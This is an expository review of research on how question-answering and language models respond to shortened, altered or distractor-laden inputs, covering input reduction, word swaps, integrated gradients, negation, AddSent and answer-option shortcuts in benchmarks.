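On SQuAD, DrQA keeps all its answers when input reduction shortens questions to an average of 2.27 words, but BiDAF's F1 falls to 25.0 when only the first two tokens of each question remain. The models' overall ability probably does not explain this difference, because their scores on full questions are almost the same (77.41 for DrQA and 77.2 for BiDAF).

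Much of the gap comes from how the experimenters choose the words, because the search can keep different words for each question. Feng and colleagues reduced "Where was the Central Secretariat based?" to "the based", and "What did Tesla establish following his Colorado experiments?" to "experiments" and a question mark. Keeping only the first word would have left "Where" and "What". No simple rule about position or word class would have selected both fragments.

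Being free to choose which word to keep can greatly increase the share of answers preserved. Suppose each word of a ten-word question has a 15% chance of preserving the model's answer on its own. Always keeping the first word then preserves 15% of answers. Trying all ten words and keeping any that works preserves 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, if the chances are independent. In practice, some passages make almost any word sufficient and others make none sufficient, so the real figure would be lower, though never below the 15% from always keeping the first word.

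The two kinds of study also measure success differently. Input reduction requires the model to give the same answer, right or wrong, while most of the fixed-rule studies measure agreement with a reference answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, then answers them again after they are shortened. It keeps 12 of its right answers and 8 of its wrong ones, and corrects 3 others. It has given the same answer to 20 questions but is right on 15. BiDAF may also have kept more of its answers than its F1 of 14.9 suggests, because a wrong answer that stays the same adds little or nothing to F1. Of the studies described here, only the 2016 VQA study reports both measures.

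Searches are evidence that some subset of a particular question's words preserves the model's answer, but not that one fixed kind of word is enough for most questions. A fixed rule can also show that such a subset exists for an individual question, as "When" does in the Sony example.

Fixed rules test the word-class claim because the researchers choose the words before seeing the model's answers. The SQuAD 1.1 results are strong evidence that the first word or the interrogatives are not usually enough to keep a model accurate. On QAngaroo, the name of the relation is nearly enough. Other rules might do better on SQuAD, such as keeping only the nouns, which none of these studies tried. The studies also did not compare their rules with keeping the same number of random words, so they cannot show whether opening words are better or worse than any others.

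Neither design shows that the model relies on these particular words when it reads the full question. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that success on part of an input shows that the part contains a useful cue, but doesn't show that models use it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) draws the same distinction for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers trained on only the second sentence beat chance, which reveals a pattern in the data but doesn't show whether a model that sees both sentences depends on it.

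Failure on a shortened input does not rule out a shortcut either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this by planting a code word in each sentence of a pair. Each code word is useless alone, but the two together identify the correct label, so a model that sees both sentences can score 100% without understanding either. A SQuAD reader could similarly depend on a match between one late word in the question and one word in the passage. Keeping only the first word of the question would remove that match, so BiDAF's fall from 77.2 to 14.9 does not prove that it uses the whole question.

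## Swapping and adding words in questions

Searches and fixed rules both leave fragments, and it is often unclear how a model should respond to them. Replacing a word avoids much of this problem. In an example from *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020), a BERT model was asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" and correctly answered "San Mateo" with a confidence of 0.98. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", the model still answered "San Mateo", with a confidence of 0.99.

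The new question is grammatical and of normal length, so shortening can't explain the unchanged answer. Its meaning is also different. The passage doesn't mention Oppenheimer being renamed, so the model should abstain, which it can do because it was trained on SQuAD 2.0.

Replacing a word removes one word and adds another in the same step, so if the model's answer changes, the cause may be the loss of the old word or the presence of the new one. A person also has to check that the new question calls for a different answer, because a synonym would leave the meaning unchanged.

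### Integrated gradients

Mudrakarta and colleagues used integrated gradients to help choose which words to replace or add. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced this method. An ordinary gradient measures how the model's confidence responds to a tiny change in the input. If confidence has levelled off near its maximum, the gradient is close to zero even for a word that the answer depends on. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up gradients along a straight path from an uninformative input, called the baseline, to the real one.

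Let x be the embeddings of the question's words, x′ the baseline and F(x) the probability of the model's answer, with the context constant. The score for the i-th number in the embeddings is

$$IG_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A word's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding. A program approximates the integral by adding up the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the path, which usually comes within 5% of the exact value.

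Mudrakarta and colleagues used an empty question as the baseline, replacing every word with padding and leaving the image, table or passage unchanged. The scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), the probability on the full question minus the probability on the empty one. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, for example, the scores sum to 0.6.

How the words share that amount can be misleading, because the method does not describe interactions between words. Take an invented question with two words, where x₁ and x₂ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present):

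| Model's behaviour | F | Gradient for either word at α | Score of each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both words | 0.2 + 0.6x₁x₂ | 0.6α | 0.3 |
| Needs only one of them | 0.2 + 0.6(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) | 0.6(1 − α) | 0.3 |

The scores are identical, but deleting one word lowers confidence by 0.6 in the first row and has no effect in the second. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a much more general result about a class of methods that includes integrated gradients. Without strong extra assumptions, nobody can conclude that such scores predict a moderately flexible model's behaviour on altered inputs better than random guessing.

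The zero-vector baseline is also open to question. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a valid input for a text model, although they found that it works well. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that models that generate text one token at a time never learned to treat zeros or padding as an absence of information.

The main results of Mudrakarta and colleagues do not depend on the scores being right, because the scores, like LIME's deletion order, were used only to choose which questions to try.

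### Questions about images

One test question for an image question-answering model was "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" The model correctly answered "very", and few words in the question had high attribution scores, among them "how" and "bricks". The model also answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were, and when asked "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building".

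To measure this behaviour across the dataset, Mudrakarta and colleagues ranked words by how often each had the highest score in its question. They then deleted all but the top-ranked words from every question. This is a fixed rule, like keeping only the first word, but the ranking is based on the model's own scores.

When "color" was the only word kept in the questions, the model preserved more than half of its original accuracy of 61.1%. Most questions about images don't contain "color", so they were left empty. Even with every question empty, the model keeps 44.3% of its original accuracy, or about 27 points. Half of 61.1 is about 30.6, so keeping "color" may have added as little as 3.5 points. The next words on the list are "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that the model uses such words to determine what type of answer to give, then chooses among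 the few answers of that type that suit the image.

If so, the subject of the question should matter less to the model than to a person. They tested this by replacing the subject with each of ten words that consistently had low scores, such as "childhood", "copyrights" and "tweet". On average, the model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. The image alone can account for at most about 44% of the original correct answers, so the other unchanged answers must have depended on other words in the question.

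The 75.6% figure is not a rate of clear mistakes. A question like "What color is the childhood?" has no right answer, but the model can only output one of its 3,000 answers. The researchers also chose replacement words that they expected to have little effect. A subject that fits the picture, such as "car" in place of "bus", might well have changed more answers.

Adding words had the opposite effect. Mudrakarta and colleagues put phrases with no real content in front of every question. They built some phrases from high-scoring words and, as controls, others from low-scoring words.

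| Phrase before the question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1 |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7 |
| "in not many words" | 32.5 |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5 |
| All three combined | 19 |
| "tell me" (control) | 51.3 |
| "answer this" (control) | 55.7 |
| "answer this for me" (control) | 49.8 |
| All three controls combined | 46.9 |

In the combined rows, a question counts as right only if the model answers it correctly with every phrase in the group, so those rows give the worst case. The results for single phrases are easier to interpret. "In not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, but the first lowers the model's score by 28.6 points and the second by 11.3. Extra length or an unfamiliar opening therefore explains only part of the drop, and most of it must come from the particular words. "Many" is an obvious candidate because it usually appears in questions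 about numbers.

### Questions about tables

The table model, Neural Programmer, answers a question by choosing four operations and the columns to apply them to. It answered 33.5% of full questions correctly. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", it chose an operation that takes the first row of the table. This gave the right answer only because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals. The word "gold" had the highest score in favour of that operation, while "most" counted against it.

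Mudrakarta and colleagues repeated the word-list test and found that five words were enough for the model to retain more than half of its accuracy. Four of them are "many", "number", "after" and "total". The fifth is a marker that the system adds when part of the question matches the table. The model also kept a separate set of numbers that indicate which columns match the question. Both the marker and these numbers may have given the model information about deleted words, so it probably needs more of the question than the test suggests.

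Phrases without content did even more harm here than in the image model:

| Added phrase | Accuracy with phrase before question (%) | Accuracy with phrase after question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "in not many words" | 15.6 | 11.2 |
| "in not a lot of words" | 20.6 | 10.0 |
| "if its all the same" | 21.8 | 18.7 |
| "one way or another" | 23.5 | 20.0 |
| "please answer" (control) | 32.3 | 30.7 |
| "do you know" (control) | 31.2 | 29.5 |

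Together, the first four phrases reduced accuracy to 3.3%, while the two controls together reduced it to 27.1%. The first group had twice as many phrases, which gave the model more chances to fail, but each phrase also reduced accuracy more than either control did. The scores indicate that this is because "not" tends to trigger the operations for the next row, the last row and the minimum, and "same" tends to trigger those for the next row and the most frequent entry. These words have the same effect in a polite aside as in a question that needs the operation.

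Some right answers also depended on words that seem unnecessary. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the next-row operation, and the model answered wrongly without "at". Mudrakarta and colleagues listed stop words by hand, leaving out words like "after" that can carry meaning in a question about a table. They deleted the stop words from the questions the model had answered correctly, and accuracy fell from 33.5% to 28.5%.

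Deleting these words made about 15% of the right answers wrong. The test covered only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so it could not show whether deletion would have corrected any wrong answers. The loss still matters for ordinary users, who often leave out such words and might type just "top ethnicity".

### Changing the verb

Rychalska and colleagues edited the verbs in questions in three ways, which together left 90.5% of DrQA's answers unchanged. They replaced main verbs with antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that links related words. Where WordNet had no antonym, they substituted a random verb without checking that it made sense. They also negated auxiliary verbs such as "is" and "does".

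Swapping in a random verb may produce nonsense, and keeping the old answer is then hardly an error. An antonym or a negation usually changes the meaning, but the passage may not answer the new question. For example, one edited question was "Which art museum doesn't Notre Dame administer?" If the passage names only one museum, a model that has to select a span has no clearly better choice than that museum. Rychalska and colleagues do not report results separately for the three edits, so we can't tell how many of the unchanged answers were clearly wrong.

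DrQA's mean certainty also hardly changed, from 0.61 with the original questions to 0.60 with the edited ones. This makes it less likely that the edits usually came close to changing the answer. But the mean could also have stayed about the same if certainty rose for some questions and fell for others.

To look for the cause inside DrQA, they measured the attention scores that determine how much each word contributes to the question vector. Nouns averaged 5.43 and verbs 2.32, but the low figure for verbs is mostly due to auxiliaries, which averaged 0.63. Other verbs averaged 4.16, about three-quarters of the figure for nouns, so the model does not appear to disregard them.

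Attention is also an incomplete measure of influence. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a word can affect a recurrent network's output through the network's memory as well as through attention. In DrQA, the vector at a noun's position also carries information about the words around it, including the verb.

Rychalska and colleagues blame the data. A particular noun usually appears in only one sentence of a SQuAD passage, so a model can find the answer without comparing verbs. They suggest adding passages in which the same people and things appear repeatedly with different verbs.

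### Replacement when the model can abstain

Welbl and colleagues tested a BERT model that, unlike the model in the verb study, could decline to answer. They searched for altered questions that raised the model's confidence in its original answer. To alter a question, they replaced words with others of the same part of speech, or names with others of the same type.

The search succeeded for more than 60% of questions when one word was replaced and at most 32 options were tried, and for up to 95% with more replacements and options. Replacing names was harder, but it still worked for 54.7% with the largest reported budget.

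Not all of these altered questions were fair tests. When Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful cases of each kind, only 51% of the word replacements and 84% of the name replacements gave a valid question with a different answer or none. Multiplying these shares by the success rates gives roughly 48% and 46%, so the two methods find clear errors at about the same rate. Both methods search for replacements that leave the model's answer unchanged, so random replacements would do so less often.

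Training on altered questions labelled as unanswerable cut the success rate for name replacements from 54.7% to 18.9%. The F1 score on ordinary SQuAD 2.0 questions stayed at 76.5 because a gain on unanswerable questions offset a loss of about five points on answerable ones. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model abstaining more readily.

A further experiment suggests the model also learned to use more of the question. Welbl and colleagues trained BERT on passages with only one possible answer of the right type, then tested it on passages with several. On questions about numbers, adding the altered questions to the training data raised F1 from 48.0 to 58.9. This fits the diagnosis of Rychalska and colleagues, since a model can usually answer using only part of the question if each training passage contains only one candidate.

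### Negation in current language models

Recent models show these failures too. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not" or a similar expression into questions, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Such questions are easy to answer correctly, since any city except Madrid would do here. Yet the eight models they tested repeated their original answers to 37% to 71% of the questions they had first answered correctly. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The questions are odd, though, and some people might also take "not" for a mistake.

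An added word can affect a model's processing even when the answer stays the same. Yoon and colleagues examined a component of Gemma 3-12B that helps to retrieve the original answer by attending to words such as "Spain". Adding "not" reduced the share of attention on those words from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model handled the negation successfully, and from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. In the failures, the effect was too weak to change the answer.

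*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap with simpler prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___". Six models preferred the right word to the wrong one in only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts. Yet adding the negation shifted their preference toward the right word in 95% to 98% of cases. Counting only changed answers, as the verb study mostly did, would miss about half of these shifts.

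Other parts of the input can also keep a model from changing its answer when the wording changes. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) made changes such as "max" to "min" in programming problems and ran the models' programs on the original tests. They counted a failed test as a sign that the model had adapted to the change, which happened 54% of the time. Some of those programs were probably just wrong, since the models also failed 8% to 15% of the unaltered problems. When the researchers replaced the descriptive function name with a neutral one, the median pass rate on the original tests fell from 46% to 34%, apparently because the descriptive name had led models to solve the original problem.

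### Overstability and oversensitivity in the same model

A model can keep its answer when the subject of the question changes but lose it when someone adds "in not many words". Both results are to be expected if the model uses certain words as cues for a type of answer or an operation. Adding a cue would then have a large effect and replacing a word that is not a cue would have little, regardless of how much the words contribute to the meaning.

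*DuReader_robust* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) measured both faults in three Chinese reading models. Rewording a question without changing its meaning changed the answer 16% to 23% of the time. BERT, for example, correctly chose opaque amber when asked which kind "is more expensive", but clear amber when asked which "has the higher price". The models also did poorly on misleading passages that shared many words with the question. Their exact match there was 17% to 28%, compared with about 67% to 71% on ordinary questions. The researchers selected many of these examples because at least one model had failed on them, so failures would be less common in a random sample. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) reports both faults in models that grade essays.

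These results contradict the claim that function words are irrelevant to question-answering models. "At" determined the table model's answer to the ethnicity question, and "not" and "many" helped cause large drops in the accuracy of two models. Such words can also affect current language models. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), removing "and" from a model's reasoning changed the next word it predicted.

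Adding a function word to a question could change the answer even if the same word is unnecessary in another question. Basaj and colleagues only deleted words, and the verb study only changed verbs, so neither shows how DrQA would answer a question beginning with "in not many words".

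## What the context contributes when the question says little

The experiments so far changed the question and kept the context the same. Changing the context instead helps to explain why a single word of the question can be enough for a model to answer. If a passage contains only one date, "when" identifies it as clearly as a full question would.

### Counting the possible answers

Suppose the question word indicates the type of answer, such as a date, and the passage contains m candidates of that type. If one of them is the right answer, a reader that picks among them at random is right 1/m of the time. It is always right with one date, right half the time with two, and right a quarter of the time with four.

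Across a dataset, the expected score from guessing at random among the m candidates in each passage is the average of 1/m, which can be much higher than 1 divided by the average of m. If half the passages contain one date and half contain four, the average is 2.5 dates, and 1/2.5 is 0.40, but the guesser is right (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 of the time. Passages with a single candidate therefore raise the score a good deal, even when the average number of candidates is high.

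More generally, a fragment is enough when all the full questions it could have come from have the same answer. If s stands for the words that remain and q for a possible full question, the best guess follows from

$$P(a \mid s, c) = \sum_{q} P(q \mid s, c)\,P(a \mid q, c)$$

The first factor is the probability of each full question, given the fragment and the context. The second is the probability that a is the answer to that question. If the passage contains only one date, "when" could stand for dozens of questions, but that date answers all of them.

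Basaj and colleagues explain their one-word result similarly. They say that in a short passage on one topic, the network "needs just a single keyword to infer the likely remainder of the question". But the formula describes an ideal guess, and a model can reach the same answer without reconstructing any question.

Suppose an invented passage begins "Lindqvist repaired the bridge in 1931" and more dates may appear later in it. The question is "When did Lindqvist repair the bridge?", and a model returns 1931 only if the question words it receives rule out every other date. The model always needs "when", because no other word in the question shows that the answer is a date.

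| Sentences added to the passage | Shortest question that gives 1931 | Necessary words besides "when" |
|---|---|---|
| None | When | None |
| Reyes painted it in 1950. | When Lindqvist, or When repair | None |
| Lindqvist painted it in 1950. | When repair | repair |
| Lindqvist painted it in 1950. Reyes repaired it in 1962. | When Lindqvist repair | Lindqvist, repair |

In the second row, "when" is no longer enough, but adding either "Lindqvist" or "repair" is, because each rules out 1950 on its own. "Repair" becomes necessary only when the competing sentence is also about Lindqvist. "Bridge" never helps, because every sentence is about the bridge. The number of words a question needs depends on how many candidates there are and how similar the sentences around them are.

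### Finding the right sentence

In a sample of SQuAD questions that Sugawara and colleagues inspected by hand, only about a fifth had a single candidate answer. For the rest, a model can often find the right sentence by looking for words from the question.

Sugawara and colleagues measured how often word overlap with the question identifies the sentence that contains the answer. They dropped stop words, reduced the other words to their stems, and counted how many of the question's words occurred in each sentence of the passage. For 76.3% of SQuAD questions, the sentence with the most matches contained the answer. The passages average 5.2 sentences, so a randomly chosen sentence would contain the answer about a fifth of the time.

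BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 on questions whose answer is in the sentence most similar to the question, and 66.4 on the others. Overlapping words evidently make a question easier, but BiDAF must also use other information, because a model that always took its answer from the most similar sentence would score close to zero on the second group.

The method is less reliable for longer texts. The most similar sentence contains the answer to 46.3% of questions in NewsQA and 20.5% in TriviaQA, where the texts average about 30 sentences.

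In their later study, Sugawara and colleagues tested whether a model needs to know what the matching words mean. They replaced every word in the passage and the question with its part of speech and a number, so that "Virgin Mary", for example, became "noun7 noun8" in both places. They assigned new numbers for each passage so that a model could not learn what any label stood for. After retraining on this text, BERT-large scored an F1 of 61.2 on SQuAD, compared with 91.5 on ordinary text.

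The labels still showed which of the question's words also appeared in the passage, and in what order, so the result doesn't mean that BERT could do without those words. BERT lost their meaning but could still answer many questions by matching patterns. People can do this too. Of 20 questions that BERT had answered correctly in their original form, the researchers judged 70% still answerable from the labels.

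Meaning matters more when there is more text to search. HotpotQA normally comes with extra paragraphs that don't contain the answer. Removing them raised BERT's F1 by about 13 points on ordinary text (from 63.6 to 76.3), but by about 40 points when the words were replaced and the model could only match labels (from 16.8 to 56.4). Part of the larger gain may be because long strings of labels are hard to learn from.

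These results explain how a short question can be enough even when the passage contains several candidate answers. One content word may identify the relevant sentence, and a question word may then identify the type of answer within it. If the content word occurs in several sentences, the model will usually need a second content word.

### Taking away the question or the context

Removing the question measures the context's contribution more directly. In the word-list test, the image model that Mudrakarta and colleagues tested kept 44.3% of its accuracy when every question was empty. They also compared the operations that Neural Programmer, the table model, chose for a full question with those it chose for an empty one. On average, 36.9% of the operations were the same.

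Some of those matches mean little, because the seven default programs that Mudrakarta and colleagues list for an empty question all begin with the operation "reset" and end with "print". The operations in between are more informative. For tables of medals, the default program often excludes the last row. This is sensible if that row gives the totals, but if the table has no row of totals, it can remove the right answer.

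The model also depends on the order of the rows. When Mudrakarta and colleagues tested it on tables with reordered rows, its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%. The gold-medal question is an example of this weakness.

Kaushik and Lipton trained some reading models without useful questions and others without useful passages. For the first group, they paired each passage with a random question. For the second, they replaced each passage with a random one or with gibberish that still contained the possible answers. For SQuAD, they scattered the answers to all the questions about a passage among random words. The results below are F1 scores for SQuAD and accuracies for the other datasets.

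| Dataset | Full input | Passage only | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 14.8 | 4.0 |
| CNN (news summaries) | 77.8 | 38.3 | 25.6 |
| Who-did-What (news) | 67.0 | 52.2 | 41.8 |
| Children's books, missing verbs | 52.5 | 36.0 | 55.7 |

In the last three datasets, the "question" is a sentence with a gap. Who-did-What gives an average of 3.5 candidate names, so random guessing would score about 29% if every question had close to that number. The passage-only model scores 52.2%. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the model learned facts about particular people, which would help it guess the answer.

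The 1/m estimate is only a starting point, because a trained model seldom treats all m candidates as equally likely. The CNN dataset replaces names with anonymous labels, yet the passage-only model still scores 38.3% on it, even with an average of 26 entities to choose from. The model may have learned that the answer tends to occur early or often in the passage.

SQuAD looks much better designed by this measure, but its passage-only score is low partly because it has several questions about each paragraph. If a paragraph has five questions with different answers, a model that always gives the same answer for that paragraph can get only one right. The low score therefore shows that a model can't tell from the passage alone which question the worker asked, though it may need only a small part of the question to work that out.

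For the children's books, the model that saw only the sentence with the gap did better than the one that also saw the story. Choosing a suitable verb for the gap mainly requires knowing how English sentences work. If editing the story didn't change a model's answers on these items, that would not be surprising, and it would be little evidence of how the model reads.

### Adding a competing answer

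If a model uses only part of a question, adding a sentence that matches that part should mislead it. Jia and Liang tested this on 1,000 SQuAD questions with a method called AddSent, which works in four steps:

1. Change some words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
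3. Combine them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject sentences that contradict the real answer, then add one of the remaining sentences to the end of the passage.

AddSent adds a sentence to the passage without changing the question or its correct answer. For each question, it tries up to five approved sentences and uses the one that makes the model's answer worst. Across 16 models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

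People's F1 fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop came from taking the worst of several attempts. With one randomly chosen sentence, people scored 89.2, while the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely fell from about 76 to about 43.

The extra candidate can explain only part of this fall. If a passage has three candidates of the right type, adding a fourth cuts a random guesser's accuracy from 1/3 to 1/4, a loss of a quarter, but the four models lost more than two-fifths of their F1. In 96.6% of the cases where AddSent turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer came from the added sentence, probably because that sentence resembled the question.

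Counting shared words doesn't fully predict which sentence a model will choose. Sugawara and colleagues tested BiDAF on passages with AddSent sentences. In about two-thirds of cases, the real answer was still in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. BiDAF's F1 on those questions was only 58.2, but rose to 81.1 when the researchers removed all the other sentences.

Models were more likely to resist AddSent when the question was short. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the cases where one version of BiDAF kept the right answer, but only 11.8% of those where it failed. Jia and Liang explain that when one word of a long question is changed, the added sentence still matches many of the others, while changing one content word of a short question can make the added sentence irrelevant. This suggests that content words affect the model's choice, even though it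 can often answer without some of them.

Jia and Liang also trained BiDAF on passages with added sentences, which raised its F1 against AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) therefore proposes varying both the position of the sentence and the fake answers during training.

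Mudrakarta and colleagues used integrated gradients to predict which added sentences would mislead a model called QANet. They took 1,000 pairs of a question and an added sentence, all with questions that QANet had answered correctly before the sentence was added. The added sentence failed to mislead QANet in 492 pairs. It failed in 63% of the pairs where it lacked a noun or adjective that had a high score in the question, and in 40% of the rest.

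This is better evidence about what QANet relies on than a one-word question would be, because the question stays complete. Based on the percentages, the first group contained roughly 400 pairs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But sentences that lack an important word may also share fewer words with the question overall. Mudrakarta and colleagues do not compare their scores with a simple count of shared words, which might predict failures just as well.

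Putting an important word from the question back into the added sentence made several failed attacks succeed. For "Who was Count of Melfi", adding "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" had no effect, but changing "Bracco" to "Melfi" misled the model. In three of the five repaired examples, the sentence was also moved to the start of the passage, so the restored word may not have been the only cause.

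### Images and answer options in current models

Researchers now run similar tests on models that combine language with images or video. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, includes a test that removes the question. The model receives the image and the options for multiple-choice items, and only the image for open-ended items.

Other evaluations remove the image or video. *MMGist* (2026) reports 66.7% accuracy without images on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. It explains that the wording of a question or its options can give away the answer, and that models may already know the relevant facts. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 58.2% and 63.4% on three video benchmarks without seeing any video.

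Models score highly on some benchmarks without the image, but in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 1% and 9% without it. The high scores on other benchmarks therefore depend on how the questions are written as well as on how much the models know.

A list of answer options is also part of the context, and it can reveal a lot about the answer. MMMU-Pro has ten options per question, so random guessing would score 10%, but *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy without the image or the question, using only the options. The options therefore narrow down the answer much more than a passage with ten equally likely dates does.

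Researchers disagree about what such scores mean. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 language models on 15 benchmarks and concluded that many of them exploit the options. One measure compares a model's accuracy with options, A_opt, with its accuracy when it has to write its own answer, A_free. If there are k options, they calculate

$$E = A_{opt} - \left(A_{free} + \frac{1 - A_{free}}{k}\right)$$

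The part in brackets is the score the model would get if it correctly answered the questions it can answer without options and guessed at random on the rest. Suppose it answers 60% of questions correctly without options and 90% with four options. Guessing on the remaining 40% would raise its score from 60% to 70%, so E is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Nearly all the models did better with options than guessing could explain.

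A positive E can come from valid reasoning. If the question is an equation, for example, a model can try each option and see which one fits. This is easier than solving the equation, and a user who needs the solution normally has no options to try, so the score overstates how well the model would do for that user.

Raman and colleagues also hid the questions and asked the models to choose from the options. Models trained to reason before answering did better than the others, and the best scored about 13 points above chance. The researchers then replaced one option with "No other option is correct", which was the right choice a quarter of the time. The reasoning models' average lead over the others fell from 12.6 points to 5.3.

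Part of that fall may come from the new option itself. The reasoning models chose it 56% of the time and often treated the task as a trick question in their written reasoning. A model that does this can do badly even if the other options still contain useful clues.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) that answering correctly without seeing the question is not always a flaw. They gave 12 language models only the answer options from three benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, where guessing would score about 25%. An older model, BERT-large, had scored 29.9% in a similar test on the harder part of ARC.

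To find out how the models chose answers without seeing the question, Balepur and colleagues classified 180 samples of written reasoning from three of them. Sometimes the models relied on shallow clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements or tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, when a model guessed the question and then chose the correct answer, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer.

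Guessing the question corresponds to the first factor in the formula above, with no question words left. It requires some of the knowledge the benchmark is meant to test. However, a model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer. The samples passed several checks, including a test of whether another model could predict the answer from the reasoning, but Balepur and colleagues still treat them as soft evidence.

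In one of their examples, the researchers changed the options, which makes the result easier to interpret. The question asks which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, which is the correct answer, but it did so because the engine was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which would also be correct, the model chose the glass bottle.

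The two papers are largely compatible. Raman and colleagues ask whether a multiple-choice score predicts how a model will do without options, while Balepur and colleagues ask whether a right answer without the question reveals a defect. A model can guess the hidden question intelligently and still get a score too high to predict how it would do without options.

Suppose a model sees only the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. It could choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two cases by having models answer and then guess the question. It classifies a correct answer as a shortcut if the guessed question doesn't match the real one. These classifications agreed with human judgements in 82% of test cases.

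Even a matching question does not prove sound inference, because the model may remember the question from its training. The same tool found 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a popular benchmark, on public web pages.

### Memorised questions as a hidden context

A model that has memorised a benchmark can also draw on that memory, which the experimenter doesn't supply and can't easily remove. It may then be able to identify the full question from even a short fragment.

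Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested this with mathematics problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-7B the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", it completed the original problem word for word with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" and gave the right answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B wrote a different problem and answered that.

In the main comparison, a model received only the first 60% of each problem. The two measures were how often it restored the missing text exactly and how often its continuation contained the right answer.

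| Model | Problems | Text restored (%) | Right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 1.0 |

MATH-500 had been public for years, while this version of LiveMathBench was new. If Qwen were simply good at guessing how problems end, it should have restored some of the LiveMathBench problems too. Two sets from the same competition, AIME, show a similar contrast. Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones, although each set has only 30 problems.

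Restoring the missing text is weaker evidence of memorisation when less of the problem is cut. Given the first 80%, both models restored about 5% of the LiveMathBench problems, presumably because some endings are easy to predict. Researchers trying to detect memorised questions should therefore compare old and new problems at the same cut, as Wu and colleagues did.

In a deletion experiment, a model can answer correctly from half a problem because it has memorised the other half. The deleted words may still be essential to the answer. SQuAD has been public since 2016, so a current language model could have seen many of its questions and passages in training.

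Changing the passage can show whether an answer comes from the passage or from memory. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) changed a passage to say that Seattle's Space Needle was in New York. A model that answers "New York" is using the passage. To study answers from memory, they replaced the city's name with a meaningless symbol.

They then looked for the parts of three language models that produced each kind of answer. About ten attention heads, the components that pass information between words, accounted for most of the effect when the models copied from the passage. More than 30 were needed for a comparable effect when the models answered from memory, and the two groups had little in common, so the same model can reach an answer in quite different ways. But they had designed these passages to separate the two sources. When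 a passage agrees with the answer the model would give from memory, an unchanged answer doesn't show which source the model used.

### When using the context is a fault

A person or a model given only the word "when" and a passage with one date can sensibly guess that date. The model's guess doesn't show whether it would ignore the rest of the question if it had it.

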